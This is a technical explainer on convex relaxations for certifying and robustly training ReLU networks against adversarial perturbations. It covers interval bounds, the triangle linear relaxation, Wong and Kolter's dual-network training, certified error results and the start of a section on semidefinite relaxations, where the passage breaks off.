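# Convex relaxations for certifying and training neural networks against adversarial perturbations, and their robust versions

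## The worst-case problem, uncertainty sets and what a convex bound can promise

A neural network that classifies images can change its answer when someone alters the image by an amount too small for a person to notice. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification of Machine Learning Models* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) reproduces a well-known example in which a network labels a picture of a panda as a gibbon after faint noise is added. The noise is an adversarial perturbation, a change δ that an adversary picks from some allowed set. Certification takes a finished network and one input and tries to prove that no allowed perturbation changes the network's decision on that input. Robust training chooses the network's weights so that it resists perturbations from the start.

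Certifying a network and training it to be robust both involve searching for the worst allowed perturbation. For neural networks this search is non-convex, so it can have many local optima, and no efficient general method can tell whether a better one remains. A convex relaxation replaces the search with a convex problem whose feasible set contains the original one. Standard solvers handle convex problems reliably, but because the feasible set is larger, the answer is only a bound on the true worst case.

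### Networks, margins and the worst case

A ReLU network alternates affine maps with one simple non-linear function, ReLU(a) = max(0, a), which acts on each coordinate separately. In the form that Bertsimas, Boix and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Upper Bounds for Adversarial Training*, use, an input x passes through

z¹ = W¹x + b¹, and then zˡ = Wˡ ReLU(zˡ⁻¹) + bˡ for l = 2, …, L,

where the matrices Wˡ hold the weights and the vectors bˡ the biases. The result is always a piecewise linear function of x. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives a tiny instance with three hidden neurons: ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂), which equals the larger of x₁ and x₂.

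The last layer of a classifier outputs one score per class, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score. The margin of the correct class y against a rival j is the difference of their scores, z_y − z_j, and the network errs when some margin is negative. The uncertainty set is the set of perturbations against which a guarantee must hold, usually a norm ball ‖δ‖p ≤ ε. The ℓ∞ norm limits the change in each pixel to ε, the ℓ2 norm limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, and the ℓ1 norm limits the sum of the absolute changes. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, cautions that such a ball makes the adversary's power explicit but does not fully capture what people see as similar. A guarantee for the ball does not cover inputs outside it, such as a rotated image.

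Certification is then an optimisation problem. For each rival class, find the smallest margin that any δ in the uncertainty set can produce. If all these minima are positive, the network has a certificate at x. Training puts the same inner problem inside an outer one:

minimise over the weights θ the average over the data of max over δ of loss(θ; x + δ, y).

The inner maximum is the worst-case loss at a data point, and adversarial training minimises its average, exactly or approximately. A bound on margins also gives a bound on this loss. Bertsimas and colleagues prove that for losses that depend only on score differences and grow with them, such as the usual cross-entropy loss, the worst-case loss is at most the loss evaluated at the worst difference for each rival class. This bound can be loose, because no single perturbation δ need achieve all the worst differences at once.

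### Why exact certification is hard

Without ReLUs, the problem would be a linear program, because a network of affine layers is itself affine and we would be minimising an affine margin over a box. The difficulty comes from the ReLUs, each of which contributes an "or" in Bollig's translation of networks into logic. Either the neuron's input is at most zero and its output is zero, or the input is positive and the output equals it. Only one branch is needed if the input keeps one sign over the whole uncertainty set, but an unstable neuron, whose input can take either sign, needs both. With k unstable neurons, there are up to 2ᵏ combinations of branches, each of which is again a linear program. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, use this to show that the problem is solvable in polynomial time when the number of ReLU neurons is bounded.

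They also prove that no such luck holds in general, by encoding the satisfiability problem 3SAT in a network. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins three variables or negated variables by "or", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false makes every clause true. Sälzer and Lange give each of the n variables an input xᵢ between 0 and 1 and build the output from two kinds of term:

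- For each variable they add ReLU(½ − xᵢ) + ReLU(xᵢ − ½). This equals ½ when xᵢ is exactly 0 or 1 and is smaller in between.
- For each clause they subtract ReLU(1 − s), where s adds xᵢ for every plain variable in the clause and 1 − xᵢ for every negated one. At 0/1 inputs this penalty is 0 when the clause is true and 1 when it is false.

The output therefore never exceeds n/2 on the box, and it reaches n/2 exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment. In certification terms, the box is an ℓ∞ ball of radius ½ around (½, …, ½), and the margin, n/2 minus the output, is strictly positive over the whole ball exactly when no satisfying assignment exists. A fast method for deciding this would also decide 3SAT quickly, so the problem is NP-hard, even for networks with a single hidden layer. The construction also repairs an earlier proof by Katz and colleagues, in which the part of the network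 meant to force inputs close to 0 or 1 allowed every value in between.

Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that even approximating the maximum of a ReLU network within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time relaxation can stay within a fixed factor of the true maximum on every network. The naive method enumerates all the linear pieces of the network, which takes time of order n^((ℓ−1)d) with n neurons per layer, ℓ layers and d inputs. They show that essentially nothing faster exists under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3SAT needs exponential time. These theorems concern the hardest networks, and a particular trained network may be much easier. The survey by Anderson and colleagues mentions an exact mixed-integer method that scales to networks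 of 100,000 neurons.

### Robust optimisation and the dual norm

Operations researchers had long studied problems of this form in planning with uncertain data. Robust optimisation, whose first published study dates from 1973, requires every constraint to hold for all values of the uncertain quantities in a given uncertainty set, without assuming a probability distribution for them. The resulting problem is called the robust counterpart of the original. In adversarial training, the weights correspond to the planner's decisions and δ is the uncertain quantity.

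A robust constraint is infinitely many constraints, one for each member of the uncertainty set. *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization* (Gorissen, Yanıkoğlu and den Hertog, 2015) reduces these to a finite list of ordinary constraints in three steps when the constraint is linear in the uncertainty. The first step replaces "for all members" with a maximum over the set, since a quantity is at most d for every member if its maximum is at most d. The second replaces this maximum with its dual, a minimisation problem with the same optimal value. The third drops the minimisation, because if the constraint holds for one feasible choice of the dual variables, it also holds for the best choice.

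For norm balls the answer has a closed form. For any vector c and radius ρ (the usual letter in robust optimisation, where work on networks often writes ε),

max of cᵀδ over ‖δ‖p ≤ ρ = ρ‖c‖q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The norm on the right is the dual norm. In the ℓ∞ case each coordinate δᵢ ranges independently over [−ρ, ρ], so the best choice is ρ times the sign of cᵢ. Each coordinate then contributes ρ|cᵢ|, and the total is ρ‖c‖₁. In the ℓ2 case the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives cᵀδ ≤ ‖c‖₂‖δ‖₂ ≤ ρ‖c‖₂, and δ = ρc/‖c‖₂ attains the bound. For c = (3, −4) and ρ = 1 the worst case is 7 under ℓ∞ and 5 under ℓ2. Under ℓ1 it is 4, because the best perturbation changes only the coordinate where |cᵢ| is largest.

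A linear classifier with margin wᵀx + b therefore has the exact worst-case margin wᵀx + b − ε‖w‖₁ under ℓ∞ perturbations, with no need for a relaxation. This expression is concave in the weights, so training with the common convex losses remains a convex problem. The term ε‖w‖₁ resembles the penalties that statisticians add to keep weights small, and the survey by Anderson and colleagues cites proofs that regularised least squares and regularised support vector machines solve robust problems of this sort. *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010) reports the same pattern for linear programs whose coefficients vary in a ball of any norm. The robust problem is still a linear program for the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ balls, but becomes a second-order cone program, a slightly harder class of convex problem, for the ℓ2 ball.

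When the constraint is not linear in the uncertain variable δ, the difficulty of the inner problem depends on whether the constraint is concave or convex in δ. If it is concave, the inner problem maximises a concave function over a convex set, so any local maximum is global and duality still turns the maximum into a minimum. *Algorithm Engineering in Robust Optimization* (2015) gives the general formula, which combines the support function of the uncertainty set (its largest value in a given direction) with a conjugate of the constraint function. If the constraint is convex in δ, finding the worst case requires maximising a convex function. *Robust convex optimization* (Bertsimas, den Hertog and colleagues, 2023) gives this as the reason such constraints are difficult to handle. The maximum lies at a corner of a polyhedral uncertainty set, but a box in d dimensions has 2ᵈ corners, which is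 2⁷⁸⁴ for an image of 28 by 28 pixels. The ℓ1 ball is a useful exception because it has only 2d corners.

In such cases, robust optimisation uses a safe approximation instead, a tractable problem whose optimal value is guaranteed to be at least the true worst case. ReLU networks are harder still because they are generally neither convex nor concave in their input. Bertsimas and colleagues give this as a main reason why the standard methods do not apply to them directly.

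The phrase "robust convex relaxation" has no fixed meaning in this literature. The nearest established term is robust convex optimisation, after *Robust Convex Optimization*, in which Ben-Tal and Nemirovski studied convex programs whose constraints must hold for all data in an uncertainty set. Here the phrase means any convex formulation, for certification or training, that remains valid over the whole uncertainty set. Validity must be required separately because "convex" can refer to the weights or to the perturbation δ, and convexity in the weights does not guarantee it. If a training problem is convex in the weights for each fixed δ, it remains so after taking the maximum over δ, but this does not make the maximum computable. A formulation that checks only a few values of δ is still convex in the weights, even though it leaves most of the uncertainty set unchecked.

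### A two-neuron example

A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons shows the difference between a true worst case and a bound. Let

g(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

let the clean input be the origin, let the uncertainty set be the ℓ∞ ball of radius 1, and let the margin be 2.5 − g(x). The network is robust if g stays below 2.5 on the square −1 ≤ x₁, x₂ ≤ 1.

Since g is a sum of convex functions, it attains its maximum at one of the four corners. At (1, 1) the first neuron gives 2 and the second gives 0. At (1, −1) the first gives 0 and the second gives 2. At both corners with x₁ = −1, both neurons give 0. The true maximum is therefore 2 and the worst-case margin is 0.5, so the network is robust.

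Interval arithmetic, the sound method that needs the least computation, bounds each neuron separately. Each neuron's input lies between −2 and 2, so each output lies between 0 and 2, and the sum lies between 0 and 4. The bound on the margin is 2.5 − 4 = −1.5, which is negative and so doesn't prove robustness. Each step is correct, but the last addition loosens the bound because it lets the first neuron reach 2 with x₂ = 1 while the second reaches 2 with x₂ = −1. Bertsimas and colleagues identify the same weakness in interval-based training methods, which assume that the worst values in all earlier layers can occur together. The difference between the bound on the sum and its true maximum, here 4 − 2 = 2, is the relaxation gap. The standard linear relaxation of the ReLU, known as the triangle bound, narrows this gap by keeping some of the link between a neuron's input and its output.

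The gap arises because practical relaxations use convex sets that are larger than necessary, not because the sets are convex. Gorissen and colleagues point out that a linear function has the same maximum over a set as over its convex hull, the smallest convex set containing it. A margin is linear in the scores, so certification would be exact if one could compute the convex hull of all the score vectors that a network produces on the uncertainty set. Practical relaxations use a larger set because this hull cannot be computed in practice, and they differ in how much they add to it.

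### False alarms and missed perturbations

The interval bound on g failed to certify a network that is in fact robust, but it cannot certify one that is not. Zhao explains why by induction over layers. If the relaxed set contains every value that the real network can produce at one layer, the next affine map preserves the containment, and so does a relaxed ReLU that contains the graph of the true one. The final bound therefore covers every real output and possibly some values the network cannot produce. A method is sound if it never issues a certificate when a harmful perturbation exists. It is complete if, given enough time, it either certifies the network or finds a harmful perturbation. Enumerating all combinations of the ReLU branches is both sound and complete, but takes exponential time.

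*Tightened Convex Relaxations for Neural Network Robustness Certification* (Anderson, Ma and colleagues, 2020) writes the safety condition so that a network is robust when the true maximum f* is at most 0. The relaxed maximum f̂* is never smaller than f*, so f̂* ≤ 0 certifies that the network is robust. A positive f̂* is inconclusive, because f* may lie on either side of zero.

Attacks err in the other direction. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) replaces the loss by its linear approximation at the clean input and takes the perturbation that is worst for that approximation. By the dual-norm argument this is δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ loss) for the ℓ∞ ball. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats smaller steps of the same kind,

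δ ← projection onto the ball of [δ + α · sign(∇ loss at x + δ)],

where α is the step size, and usually runs from several random starting points. Either method ends at one particular allowed perturbation, so the loss there is a lower bound on the worst-case loss. When an attack succeeds, it proves that the network is not robust at that input. A failed attack proves nothing, since the search may have stopped too early or begun where the gradient carries no information.

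Such a failure occurs in the example if we move the clean input to (−0.1, 0) and lower the margin to 1.5 − g(x), keeping the radius at 1. At the clean input both neurons receive −0.1 and are off, so g and its gradient are both zero. FGSM does not move, and neither does PGD if it starts there. The linear approximation puts the largest value of g at 0 + 1 · ‖0‖₁ = 0, which gives a margin of 1.5. But at δ = (1, 1) the input is (0.9, 1), where g is 1.9 and the margin is −0.4. Random starts help a good deal, because g is flat on only 30 per cent of the square around the clean input, and PGD with small steps reaches a harmful point from anywhere else. Five independent starts would all fail about once in 400 attempts. That risk is tolerable in two dimensions, but for a large network nobody knows what share of the starting points in the uncertainty set would make the search fail.

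The linear approximation is not always an upper bound on the worst case, even though it covers the whole ball and uses the same dual norm as an exact robust counterpart. If a function is convex in δ, every tangent lies below it, so the linearised version can underestimate the true worst case but never overestimate it. For a general network, it can err in either direction. Bertsimas and colleagues base one of their training methods on a linearisation of the network's scores, and they acknowledge that the resulting expression is not always an upper bound.

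Errors in solving the inner maximisation problem carry over into training. If training replaces the inner maximum with a sound upper bound, a low training loss proves that the worst-case loss on the training points is also low. Each new input still needs its own certificate. Training on attacks instead minimises a lower bound, which may be low only because the attack was weak. The survey by Anderson and colleagues reports that networks trained on FGSM examples resist FGSM but still fall to attacks with several steps, and some even score better on FGSM examples than on clean data. It also reports that training on PGD examples, which Madry and colleagues introduced, holds up much better, though it takes more computation and lowers accuracy on clean inputs. Madry and colleagues argued that PGD comes close to the true worst case because runs from many random starts level off at similar loss values.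 This is good evidence about where gradient searches end up, but there may be a worse perturbation that they do not reach.

This procedure closely resembles the "adversarial approach" in robust optimisation that Gorissen and colleagues describe. The planner solves the problem for a finite list of scenarios, looks for a scenario in the uncertainty set for which the solution fails, adds it to the list and solves again. The final solution is guaranteed because the method stops only after checking that it holds for the entire set. For a ReLU network, that check is the NP-hard worst-case problem itself. PGD is used in its place, but it cannot confirm that no violation remains.

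Considering only the clean data can cause the same kind of miss even when the training problem is convex in the weights and solved to the global optimum. Convex formulations for two-layer networks list activation patterns. Each pattern records which data points switch a neuron on, and a perturbation can produce a pattern that the clean data do not produce.

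## The linear relaxation of the ReLU and its use as a training loss

In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, Wong and Kolter (2018) built a training loss for deep ReLU networks that gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss over the uncertainty set. The "adversarial polytope" is the set of score vectors that a network can produce on the uncertainty set, and the "convex outer" polytope is a convex set that contains it. The method, first released in 2017, relaxes each neuron separately, bounds the margin over the resulting set with one backward pass through the network, and trains the weights to improve that bound.

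### The triangle around one neuron

Let a be the input of a neuron and z = ReLU(a) its output, and suppose that a stays between l and u over the whole uncertainty set. If l ≥ 0 or u ≤ 0, the neuron is linear and needs no relaxation. For an unstable neuron, with l < 0 < u, the graph of the ReLU has a bend. It runs along the horizontal axis from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and then up the diagonal to (u, u). Wong and Kolter replace it with three inequalities:

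z ≥ 0, z ≥ a, z ≤ u(a − l)/(u − l).

The third is the straight line through (l, 0) and (u, u), so the three together describe the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). No smaller convex set contains the graph, because all three corners lie on the graph and any convex set that contains them also contains the triangle. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, therefore call the triangle the optimal relaxation of a ReLU. They stress that it is optimal only for a single neuron, and their experiments suggest that all relaxations of this kind share a limit. Wong and Kolter acknowledge that Ehlers had already used the triangle in 2017 as one step inside an exact solver.

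The upper line is furthest from the true ReLU at a = 0, where the distance is −ul/(u − l). Anderson and colleagues use this distance as the worst-case error of a single neuron. With l = −2 and u = 2 it equals 1, so a neuron with input 0, whose true output is 0, can output anything up to 1 in the relaxed problem. With l = −0.1 and u = 2 the error is below 0.1, because the neuron is nearly stable.

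### Why the relaxed network covers the real one

For a whole network, let z⁰ = x + δ be the perturbed input, and let

aᵏ = Wᵏzᵏ⁻¹ + bᵏ for k = 1, …, L, with zᵏ = ReLU(aᵏ) for k < L.

The vector aᴸ holds the class scores. (The previous section denoted aᵏ by zᵏ.) Let c have the entry 1 for the correct class, −1 for one rival and 0 elsewhere, so that cᵀaᴸ is the margin. The relaxed problem minimises cᵀaᴸ over all the aᵏ and zᵏ, subject to the affine equations, the ball constraint on z⁰, and the triangle inequalities in place of each unstable ReLU. For an ℓ∞ ball, all of these constraints are linear, so the problem is a linear program.

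Soundness follows from the induction over layers in the previous section. For any allowed δ, the real network satisfies every affine equation. Each neuron's pair (a, z) lies on the graph of the ReLU, and its input lies between l and u, so the pair is inside the triangle. This makes the real scores feasible in the relaxed problem, so its minimum cannot exceed the true worst-case margin.

The proof requires valid bounds l and u. If l were −1 for a neuron whose input can reach −2, the constraints would exclude activations that the real network produces, and a harmful perturbation could go undetected.

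In the example g from the previous section, both neurons have inputs between −2 and 2, so u/(u − l) = ½ and the upper lines are

z₁ ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 and z₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2.

Adding them cancels x₂ and gives z₁ + z₂ ≤ x₁ + 2, which is at most 3 on the square. The linear program attains this value at points such as x = (1, 1) with z₁ = 2 and z₂ = 1. The triangle bound on g is therefore 3, halfway between the true maximum of 2 and the interval bound of 4. The margin bound is 2.5 − 3 = −0.5, so the method still fails to certify the network, even though it is robust. At (1, 1) the input to the second neuron is 0, where its triangle is tallest. The relaxation allows an output of 1 there instead of the true 0, which accounts for the entire gap between the triangle bound of 3 and the true maximum of 2.

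If the square has radius ε instead of 1, the three values become 2ε, 3ε and 4ε. The network is robust for any ε below 1.25, but the triangles certify it only below about 0.83 and interval arithmetic only below 0.625. The two neurons come from *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018), which uses them to compare relaxations. The paper points out that once the input is fixed, the linear program lets z₁ and z₂ vary independently, each within its own range.

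### One backward pass instead of a linear program

The linear program has a variable for every neuron, and training would require solving it for every example and every rival class at every step. *Improving the Tightness of Convex Relaxation Bounds for Training Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Zhu, Ni and colleagues, 2020) cites measurements in which solving the triangle programs took 34 to 1,523 times as long as computing a closed-form bound. Wong and Kolter avoid the solver by using the dual problem, where any feasible point gives a valid bound.

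The dual combines the constraints with non-negative weights until only constants remain. Write s = u/(u − l) for the slope of the upper line, and suppose that the margin, expressed in terms of one layer's outputs, has the coefficient μ on the output z of an unstable neuron. Multiply z ≥ 0 by p, z − a ≥ 0 by q and s(a − l) − z ≥ 0 by r, where p, q and r are all non-negative, and add the results. If p + q − r = μ, the sum rearranges to

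μz ≥ (q − rs)a + rsl.

This replaces the neuron's output with its input and a constant. The bound holds for any non-negative weights that satisfy the equation, because multiplying a true inequality by a non-negative number keeps it true. A poor choice of weights only makes the bound looser.

The best choice never combines the upper line with a lower one, since a neuron cannot lie on both except at a corner of the triangle. If μ is negative, the bound needs the largest possible z, so r = −μ and p = q = 0. If μ is positive, it needs the smallest possible z, so r = 0 and p + q = μ. The only freedom left is the share α of μ that goes to z ≥ a rather than to z ≥ 0. With [μ]₊ = max(μ, 0) and [μ]₋ = max(−μ, 0), the coefficient on the neuron's input becomes

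λ = α[μ]₊ − s[μ]₋, with 0 ≤ α ≤ 1,

and the bound gains the constant sl[μ]₋, which is negative or zero. A neuron that is always on has λ = μ, and one that is always off has λ = 0.

The affine layers need no relaxation. If λᵏ holds the coefficients on aᵏ, then substituting aᵏ = Wᵏzᵏ⁻¹ + bᵏ gives μᵏ⁻¹ = (Wᵏ)ᵀλᵏ and adds the constant (λᵏ)ᵀbᵏ. The calculation starts from λᴸ = c and works back to the input, where the dual norm gives the worst perturbation exactly. The final bound on the margin is

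J = (μ⁰)ᵀx − ε‖μ⁰‖₁ + Σₖ (λᵏ)ᵀbᵏ + Σ sl[μ]₋,

where the last sum runs over the unstable neurons. For another ℓp ball, the dual norm of μ⁰ replaces the ℓ1 norm.

This calculation is almost the same as backpropagation in ordinary training, which also multiplies by the transposed weight matrices from the last layer to the first. Backpropagation multiplies by 0 or 1 at each ReLU, but this calculation multiplies by a number between 0 and 1 at each unstable neuron. Wong and Kolter call the result a dual network. Once l and u are available, one backward pass through it evaluates J.

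The best values of α would recover the optimum of the linear program, but finding them takes another optimisation. Wong and Kolter set α = s at every unstable neuron. Then λ = sμ whatever the sign of μ, so the backward pass is linear and μ⁰ is a product of matrices applied to c. Zhu and colleagues describe the same choice geometrically, as replacing the two lower edges of the triangle with the single lower bound z ≥ sa, parallel to the upper edge. The resulting set is larger, but optimising over it has a closed-form solution.

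The choice of α does not affect the upper bound on g. The margin has coefficient −1 on both ReLU outputs and the slopes are ½, so the coefficients on the input are (−1, 0). The bias contributes 2.5, the ball −1 and each neuron ½ · (−2) = −1, which gives −0.5 as before. A lower bound on g does depend on α. The linear program gives the true minimum of 0. Fixing α = ½ gives the lower bound (x₁ + x₂)/2 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 = x₁, whose minimum is −1, even though g is a sum of ReLUs and cannot be negative.

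### How the hidden-layer bounds loosen with depth

The slopes and constants depend on the bounds l and u on each hidden neuron's input, which we compute with the same backward pass. To bound a neuron in layer k, we treat its input as the output of a network that ends there. Setting c to the unit vector for that neuron gives the lower bound l, and setting c to the negative of that vector gives −u. The bounds are exact for the first layer, where the input to a neuron with weights w and bias b ranges from wᵀx + b − ε‖w‖₁ to wᵀx + b + ε‖w‖₁. These ranges determine the triangles of the first layer, which we use to compute the ranges for the second layer, and so on. Each range is valid, so the induction in the soundness proof holds.

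Errors also pass from layer to layer. Anderson and colleagues prove that a narrower interval [l, u] gives a triangle inside the original one. A wider interval therefore gives a larger triangle, which widens the intervals of the next layer. Suppose the example network had one more neuron, with input g − 2.5. Its true input lies between −2.5 and −0.5, so it is always off. The backward pass bounds g between −1 and 3, which puts the input between −3.5 and 0.5. The relaxation therefore treats a stable neuron as unstable and lets it output up to 0.5, and the bounds for every later layer must account for that output.

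Wong and Kolter studied this effect in random networks with two inputs, four hidden layers of 100 neurons and two outputs, where they could plot the true set of outputs by covering the input square densely. At ε = 0.05 the convex set was close to the true one, but at ε = 0.25 it was much larger because more neurons were unstable. Interval bounds were much looser. In one network, the first output's true range was 1.81 to 1.85. The convex set gave nearly the same range, while interval arithmetic gave −11.68 to 13.47.

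### Training on the bound

For training, Wong and Kolter compute J for every rival class and pass the negated bounds to the usual loss as if they were the network's scores:

minimise over the weights Σᵢ loss(−J(xᵢ), yᵢ).

For cross-entropy and similar losses, this is at least as large as the worst-case loss at each training point, by the argument about score differences in the previous section. Automatic differentiation can handle every step, including the computation of l and u, so ordinary stochastic gradient descent can be used for training.

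For fixed weights, the inner problem is a linear program in the activations, but the loss is not convex in the weights because J contains products of weight matrices, with slopes that also depend on the weights. This is true even for a single neuron that stays on. Let the margin be w₂ReLU(w₁x + b₁) + b₂ with b₁ = 10, and consider inputs small enough to keep the neuron on. The margin equals x both when w₁ = w₂ = 1 and b₂ = −10, and when w₁ = w₂ = −1 and b₂ = 10. Halfway between these settings, both weights and b₂ are zero, so the margin is zero for every input. If x > ε, the worst-case margin is x − ε > 0 at both ends but zero at the midpoint. The loss is therefore higher at the midpoint than at either end, which is impossible for a convex function.

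Gradient descent may therefore stop at a poor network. Training at ε = 0.1 did not converge from some random starting weights, and Wong and Kolter avoided this by starting at ε = 0.05 and raising it gradually over the first half of training. A certificate is still valid at a poor optimum, because the proof of soundness applies to any weights.

Training also tightens the relaxation. A network can lower its loss by having fewer unstable neurons, and in the trained digit classifier only a small share were unstable in each layer. Wong and Kolter solved the linear program exactly and found that the backward-pass bound was very close to the exact optimum for this network, but not for random or conventionally trained ones. However, the term ε‖μ⁰‖₁ penalises large weights, and many of the trained filters were entirely zero. At extreme radii this penalty can dominate. In an activity-recognition task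 with ε = 1, the clean error, the error under FGSM and the certified error bound were all 81.80 per cent, which suggests that the network's output hardly depended on its input.

Zhu and colleagues later added penalties that push the real network towards the optimum of the relaxed problem. They show that the closed-form bound can be exact even when some neurons are unstable, if the relaxed optimum puts each of those neurons on the true ReLU graph. On a small network for MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, their penalties reduced the certified error at ε = 0.1 from 4.47 to 3.65 per cent.

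### Certified errors in 2017 and 2018

The certified error is the share of test images for which the method cannot prove that the network answers correctly throughout the uncertainty set. It is an upper bound on the error any attack within the set can cause. The 2017 network for MNIST had two convolutional layers with 16 and 32 filters, a layer of 100 neurons and ten outputs. For ℓ∞ perturbations of 0.1, on pixel values between 0 and 1, Wong and Kolter certified an error of at most 5.82 per cent. PGD raised the network's error from 1.80 per cent on clean images to 4.11 per cent, so the true worst-case error lies between 4.11 and 5.82 per cent. A conventionally trained network of the same kind had a lower clean error of 1.07 per cent, but PGD raised it to 81.68 per cent and the method could not certify any test image.

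The loss of clean accuracy was larger on harder data. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing, robust training raised the clean error from 9.36 to 21.73 per cent, and the certified error was 34.53 per cent.

In *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018) extended the method to larger networks and to CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They derived a dual layer for each type of operation, so that a program can assemble the dual of a whole network the way it assembles gradients. This let them train residual networks, whose skip connections pass a layer's output directly to later layers. Their larger convolutional network had four convolutional layers with 32, 32, 64 and 64 filters and two layers of 512 neurons. The residual network had four blocks with 16, 16, 32 and 64 filters, and more than 100,000 hidden neurons on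 CIFAR-10.

| Data and ℓ∞ radius | Source | Network | Clean error | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Wong and Kolter | Two convolutional layers | 1.80% | 5.82% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | Wong and colleagues | Four convolutional layers | 1.08% | 3.67% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | Wong and colleagues | Cascade of small networks | 3.13% | 3.13% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wong and colleagues | Residual network | 31.72% | 46.11% |
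| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wong and colleagues | Cascade of residual networks | 35.93% | 36.41% |

The main results of 2018 were the cascades' certified errors of 3.1 per cent on MNIST and 36.4 per cent on CIFAR-10. The best earlier figure on CIFAR-10 at this radius was 80 per cent, which Wong and colleagues credit to Dvijotham and colleagues. At 8/255, a larger radius common in work on attacks, the single residual network had a certified error of 78.22 per cent. Later work got better certified results for large ℓ∞ perturbations by training on interval bounds, even though these are looser.

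A cascade is a sequence of networks, each trained only on the examples that the earlier ones could not certify. At test time, the first network that can certify its own prediction gives the answer. The certificate covers only that network, so an allowed perturbation can still change the cascade's answer. Suppose ε = 1 and the first network classifies a number by its sign, while the second always answers "negative". The first network certifies "positive" at 1.5, since every number between 0.5 and 2.5 is positive. If an adversary moves the input by 0.9, to 0.6, the first network can't certify its answer because some numbers within 1 of the input are negative. The second network then certifies "negative".

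So the cascade figures do not bound the error of the complete system under attack. Later networks are never trained on the examples that earlier ones certified, and may misclassify them. The figures for single networks, 3.67 and 46.11 per cent, are valid bounds.

### Cost and random projections

One backward pass bounds one margin, but the method also needs l and u for every hidden neuron. Wong and Kolter compute them by passing an identity matrix forward through the network, which adds one vector for each input coordinate (784 for an MNIST image), along with one vector for each unstable neuron. In the worst case, time and memory grow with the square of the number of hidden neurons. Training the 2017 MNIST network for 100 passes over the data took about five hours on one graphics card, or roughly 3 milliseconds per image per pass. Ordinary training was between 100 and 1,000 times faster.

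The large matrices serve mainly to compute ℓ1 norms, which Wong and colleagues estimate with random vectors. Each random vector R has independent entries drawn from the standard Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped distribution with very heavy tails. For a fixed vector v, the product vᵀR has a Cauchy distribution with scale ‖v‖₁. The median absolute value of a standard Cauchy variable is 1, so the median of |vᵀR| over several draws estimates ‖v‖₁. The constants for unstable neurons can also be computed from ℓ1 norms, since [v]₊ = (|v| + v)/2. Training then passes a fixed number of random vectors through the network, usually 50, and the amount of computation grows only linearly with the number of neurons.

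In a test on a single convolutional layer, the exact method ran out of memory at just over 50,000 hidden neurons, whereas the projections handled 4.2 million in under a second. On the small MNIST network, ten projections reduced the time for a pass over the training data to less than a minute and memory use to less than 700 megabytes. The residual network on CIFAR-10 still needed 1,685 seconds per pass, or about 34 milliseconds for each of the 50,000 training images. The estimates slightly raised the certified error, which on the small MNIST network was 4.99 per cent with 50 projections and 4.48 per cent with exact bounds.

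An estimated norm can be too small, which may make the interval [l, u] too narrow and the bound unsound. This is acceptable during training, which only needs a useful direction for updating the weights, but not in a certificate. Wong and colleagues therefore recommend computing the bounds exactly at test time, when the computer no longer has to store gradients. If even that takes too much computation, they propose a different estimator that gives an upper bound on each norm with a chosen probability. The 2017 MNIST network needs 6,572 such estimates. For all of them to hold at once with 99 per cent probability, they take the largest of ten estimates for each norm, with 200 random vectors per estimate, and enlarge the result by about 28 per cent. Such a certificate has a small chance of being wrong because of the random draws, not because of any assumption about the adversary.

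## Semidefinite relaxations, which keep track of how neurons vary together

The triangle relaxation fails to certify the example g because it treats each neuron separately. The relaxation that Raghunathan and colleagues proposed also constrains products such as x₂z₁ and z₁z₂. It is a semidefinite program (SDP), a convex problem whose unknown is a symmetric matrix P that must be positive semidefinite (vᵀPv ≥ 0 for every vector v). The SDP lowers the bound on g from 3 to 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41, which is below 2.5 and therefore certifies the network.

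### From the ReLU to a matrix of products

The function z = max(0, a) is equivalent to three conditions:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ a, z² = za.

The equation forces z to be either 0 or a, and the inequalities ensure it is the larger of the two. The input range l ≤ x ≤ u can also be written as a quadratic constraint, x² ≤ (l + u)x − lu. The formulation is still exact, but the equation makes it non-convex.

For a network with one hidden layer, stack the number 1, the inputs and the activations into a vector v = (1, x, z), and let P = vvᵀ. The entries of P are all the products of two elements of v, and its first row holds the elements themselves. Quadratic conditions on v become linear conditions on P. For the first neuron of g, for instance, z₁² = z₁(x₁ + x₂) becomes

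P[z₁z₁] = P[x₁z₁] + P[x₂z₁].

The only non-convex requirement left is that P have rank one, meaning it is the outer product of a vector with itself. Raghunathan and colleagues drop this requirement but keep the top-left entry equal to 1 and P positive semidefinite. Every allowed perturbation still gives a feasible P, so the relaxed maximum is at least the true one and the method is sound. For deeper networks, v also contains the activations of the later layers, and bounds on those activations add more quadratic constraints.

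### What the off-diagonal entries add

Every positive semidefinite matrix is a table of dot products between vectors, so we can picture the relaxation as replacing each number with a vector, written here with a capital letter. The number 1 becomes a unit vector E, the value of x₁ is the component of X₁ along E, and the entry P[x₁x₂] is the dot product X₁ · X₂. In the real network all these vectors are parallel to E, but the relaxation also allows them to have components perpendicular to E.

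The equation z² = za now reads Z · (Z − A) = 0. It puts Z on a sphere with centre A/2 and radius ‖A‖/2, so the component of Z along E satisfies

z ≤ (a + ‖A‖)/2.

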